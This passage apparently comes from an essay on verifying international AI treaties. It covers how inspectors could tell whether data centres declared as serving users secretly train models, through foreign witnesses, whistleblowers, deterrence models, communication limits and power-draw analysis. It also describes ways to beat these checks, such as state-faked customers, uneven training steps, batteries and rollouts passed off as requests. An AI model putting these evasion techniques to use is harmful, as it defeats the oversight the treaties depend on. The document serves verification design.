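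Control of the identity registry does the most damage. It lets the state supply official identities for the operator's fake users (Sybils). It also makes evidence from other witnesses less reliable, because banks and phone companies check new customers against state documents, as would many issuers of anonymous credentials.

Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check whether a customer is training a model or serving one, but here the state being inspected controls the cloud company.

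An inspector can't distinguish a domestic customer's honest answer from one that the government ordered, so these answers are weak evidence, even though most of the customers may be genuine and answer honestly. Sending test requests also becomes harder, because an inspector posing as a local customer needs a phone number and a bank card from companies that could alert the operator.

The inspector can still rely on its own equipment and staff, on people and companies beyond the government's reach, and on insiders who decide to talk.

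### Checks that fail together

Suppose that checks with a bank, a registry and a carrier each catch half of false customers. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss a false customer is 0.5³ = 0.125, so together they catch 87.5%. If one ministry can defeat all three at once, so that they succeed or fail together, they still catch only 50%.

Partial dependence between the checks also limits how many false customers they can catch together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the government has arranged for every witness to lie, and that otherwise the checks fail independently. If each check catches half of the false customers overall, it must catch 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, when the government hasn't interfered. Three checks together then catch 0.7 × (1 − 0.29³), or about 68%. A hundred checks would catch 70%, because they all fail in the other 30% of cases.

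Cankaya's proposed screening room has the same weakness in hardware. Its computers check one another's results, but this helps only if they don't share a vulnerability, so they need different supply chains and as little common code as possible. Banks and registries would similarly need to be under different governments.

### Witnesses in other countries

Suppose an American inspector is checking a Chinese operator, and one of the customers is a hospital group in Brazil. The group's bank, its entry in the company register and its internet provider are all outside China's control. If the group confirms that it sent the requests, the inspector has evidence that Beijing could not have produced just by giving orders. Using foreign witnesses this way is still a proposal, and no AI agreement has tried it.

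Both sides are more likely to accept a customer from a third country as a witness than an American one. Cankaya assumes that the inspector's government may also be working with all its companies to steal the operator's secrets. Such a government could tell American customers to deny requests they had really sent, making an honest operator look guilty. Cankaya would similarly put a third party's computer in the screening room.

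The operator's government can still set up fake customers abroad. It would have to send them money, and a foreign bank would see it arrive, though circular payments can pass for ordinary purchases. It would also need directors and staff in a country whose police could investigate them. Connection records from a foreign carrier are weaker evidence, because proxied addresses are cheap.

### People who might talk

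A government that orders a bank to falsify records relies on the bank's staff to carry out the order. If 500 people know about the deception and each has a 0.2% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only ten people know, the chance is about 2%. The government therefore has good reason to write false records centrally instead of involving thousands of bank clerks. This calculation assumes that each person's chance of reporting is independent of the others', but one well-publicised prison sentence could lower all of them.

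Insiders have exposed state secrets and suffered greatly for it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona, gave photographs of it to the *Sunday Times*. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. They also suggest tracking the experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chip production, and estimate that there are hundreds to thousands of them. An inspector could ask to interview some of these experts each year. If several had stopped publishing and moved to the same site, and it was described as a customer service site, the inspector would have reason to visit it.

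### Deterring a state that wants to stay hidden

Even unreliable checks might deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who study a "covert adversary", one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. In Cankaya's summary, the checks deter cheating if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. If cheating would gain a state $10 billion and exposure would cost it $40 billion, *p* has to exceed 25%. Monthly checks that each have an independent 5% chance of success would reach that level in six months.

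This favours the inspector, who needs to catch a hidden programme only once. But the calculation assumes that every check has some chance of success. If the government controls all the witnesses, *p* may be close to zero in all twelve months. Cankaya adds that a state can practise its attacks in secret on a copy of the inspection system and use only those that work reliably.

When an inspector detects a mismatch, other governments must also be convinced that the state cheated. A mismatch may come from a software fault, and a cheating state will claim that it did. If other governments accept the evidence as proof only half the time, the inspector in the example needs to detect cheating 50% of the time instead of 25%. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, and Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning.

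The gain is also hard to estimate. A state that expects a secret lead in AI to be decisive may think no realistic penalty is large enough to deter it. Deterrence depends on the state's own estimate of *p*, which may be too low if the state is overconfident.

### Three kinds of service

The table compares three hypothetical sites, each with 100,000 chips, all declared as serving. Foreign witnesses can cover at most the share of compute that foreign customers use. The last column shows how long the remaining chips would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft treaty described earlier would ban new training runs. It assumes, for illustration, that each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

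| Service | Foreign share of compute | Chips without an independent witness | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly domestic users | 5% | 95,000 | 7 hours |
| Many foreign users | 60% | 40,000 | 17 hours |
| Classified government use | 0% | 100,000 | 7 hours |

Foreign witnesses are little help with the first site. The inspector could still check whether the declared activity is plausible, which Baker and colleagues call a sanity check. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the site would generate about 17 trillion tokens a day. In a country of 50 million people, that is roughly 350,000 tokens per resident, the length of several novels. In a country of 1.4 billion, it is about 12,000 per resident, which software agents could easily account for.

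At the second site, foreign witnesses could verify more than half the compute. This is useful if the inspector fears that the whole service is a sham, but it doesn't rule out a forbidden training run. Even if foreign customers used 99% of the site's chips, the other 1,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days.

Classified use is the hardest case because nobody can phone an intelligence agency's analysts to confirm their requests, even though the agency may have a real need for the answers. If the agency and the operator count as one party, the agency also fails the control test for an external user. An agreement could exempt classified work up to a fixed number of chips, but the table suggests that a safe number would be very small. It might be better to put classified work in separate buildings and physically limit what the chips there can do.

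### Limiting what the chips can do

Compute accounting, which adds up verified chip-hours, can work without identifying customers if other methods can establish what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart distinguish affirmative claims, that chips were doing a particular permitted job, from negative claims, that they could not have been part of a large training run. Affirmative claims leave a gap between the operations a job requires and those the chips perform. In their example, an operator declares 10²⁵ operations and its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵, so the gap is half the size of the declared job.

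Limits on communication between chips support the claim that separate groups of chips are not training one model together. Training one model across many of Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip groups, or "pods", normally means combining their gradients at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of gradients is 200 gigabytes. A pod that generates 2,000 tokens per second per chip needs only about 1 megabyte per second to send them as plain text. At that speed, sending one set of gradients would take 54 hours, whereas a training step usually takes about a second.

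The limit would have to be strict. A link fast enough to stream each token in its own 420-byte package, the size assumed earlier, would carry the gradients in about half an hour. That is far too slow for ordinary training, but might suit methods that combine results only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in such distributed training could make the limits ineffective. Tight limits would also hinder services that handle images or video.

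A pod can also train by itself. At the rate assumed above, 128 chips would take 23 days to perform 10²³ operations, the draft treaty's cap on post-training.

Scher and Thiergart rate communication limits as highly feasible within a year, using existing network equipment, physical inspections and cameras. Inspectors wouldn't need access to the operator's code or have to trust anyone in the country. The government could still cheat by expelling the inspectors, but not in secret.

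### Detecting training from power draw

An inspector could also clamp a meter around a site's power cable. As mentioned earlier, Scher and Thiergart doubt this method because an operator might disguise training with only a small sacrifice, such as a 20% slowdown. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, find that hiding training requires a larger sacrifice than that, at least in simulation.

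Their method relies on a regular cycle in the power that training uses. When many chips train one model together, they draw more power while calculating and less while exchanging results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips serving users have no shared cycle, because requests constantly join and leave the batch. The frequency of the training cycle drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The researchers adapted a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that splits the power record into 16-second frames and finds the strongest signal whose frequency changes only gradually from frame to frame.

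The test used simulated five-minute records, 200 with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method caught at least 96% of the training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. A standard fixed-frequency test caught 98% of them when the rhythm was steady but 23% when it drifted moderately. The method needs at least two meter readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, it caught 33% of the training runs.

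The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at 46 settings in all. The method still caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. Mixing training with other work didn't help the operator, even when training made up only a fifth of the load. Inserting random pauses hid at most 24% of the five-minute records and made training take 159% longer per token.

The best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. One version hid 73% of records without slowing the chips. However, the model learned less from the uneven steps, so the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after tuning the training settings. An inspector who combined evidence from successive records over a simulated day caught 44% of these runs within an hour and 87% by the end, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Most of the rest would have gone undetected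 however long the inspector watched.

The learning penalty was measured on a model with only 30 million weights and may differ for larger models. The power records came from a model of a data centre, and nobody has checked its inference half against real measurements. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of requests offline, may have a rhythm similar to that of training and cause false alarms. A battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the load. The inspector could then meter the battery, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. The method covers only training that keeps the chips in step.

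### Estimating hidden work from power draw

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, instead assume that the operator did the work it declared, and ask how much more it could have done without using a suspicious amount of energy.

The difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. On NVIDIA A100 chips, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format. Even if the inspector knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some values take more energy to multiply than others. The inspector has to allow for the higher figure, so an operator who achieves the lower one has 1.09 picojoules to spare per declared operation. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation can leave enough energy for about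 two hidden ones.

Hidden work also has to fit into the chip's spare time. The researchers calculate that, given both limits and uncertainty about the chip's idle power, hidden work could reach at most 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It may be that no real schedule can reach this bound. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run.

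Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the bound from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the inspector also knew the chips' clock speed, which no deployable method can establish. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. It falls to 0.059 if the inspector can also assume that the hidden work resembles one of two tested pieces of a language model and that the chip was never cold and idle.

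These results come from the A100s' own energy counters, and Kimpson and colleagues don't extend them to a whole site. If the 0.059 figure applied to a site with 100,000 chips, the hidden work would equal the output of 5,900 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five days at the rate assumed earlier.

All these methods would probably miss rollouts. Generating rollouts doesn't require pods to exchange gradients, and it lacks the rhythm of training. If the operator declares the rollouts as customers' requests, there is also no extra energy use to explain. The weight updates could take place at another site, so an inspector couldn't recognise rollouts at this one without knowing who sent the requests.
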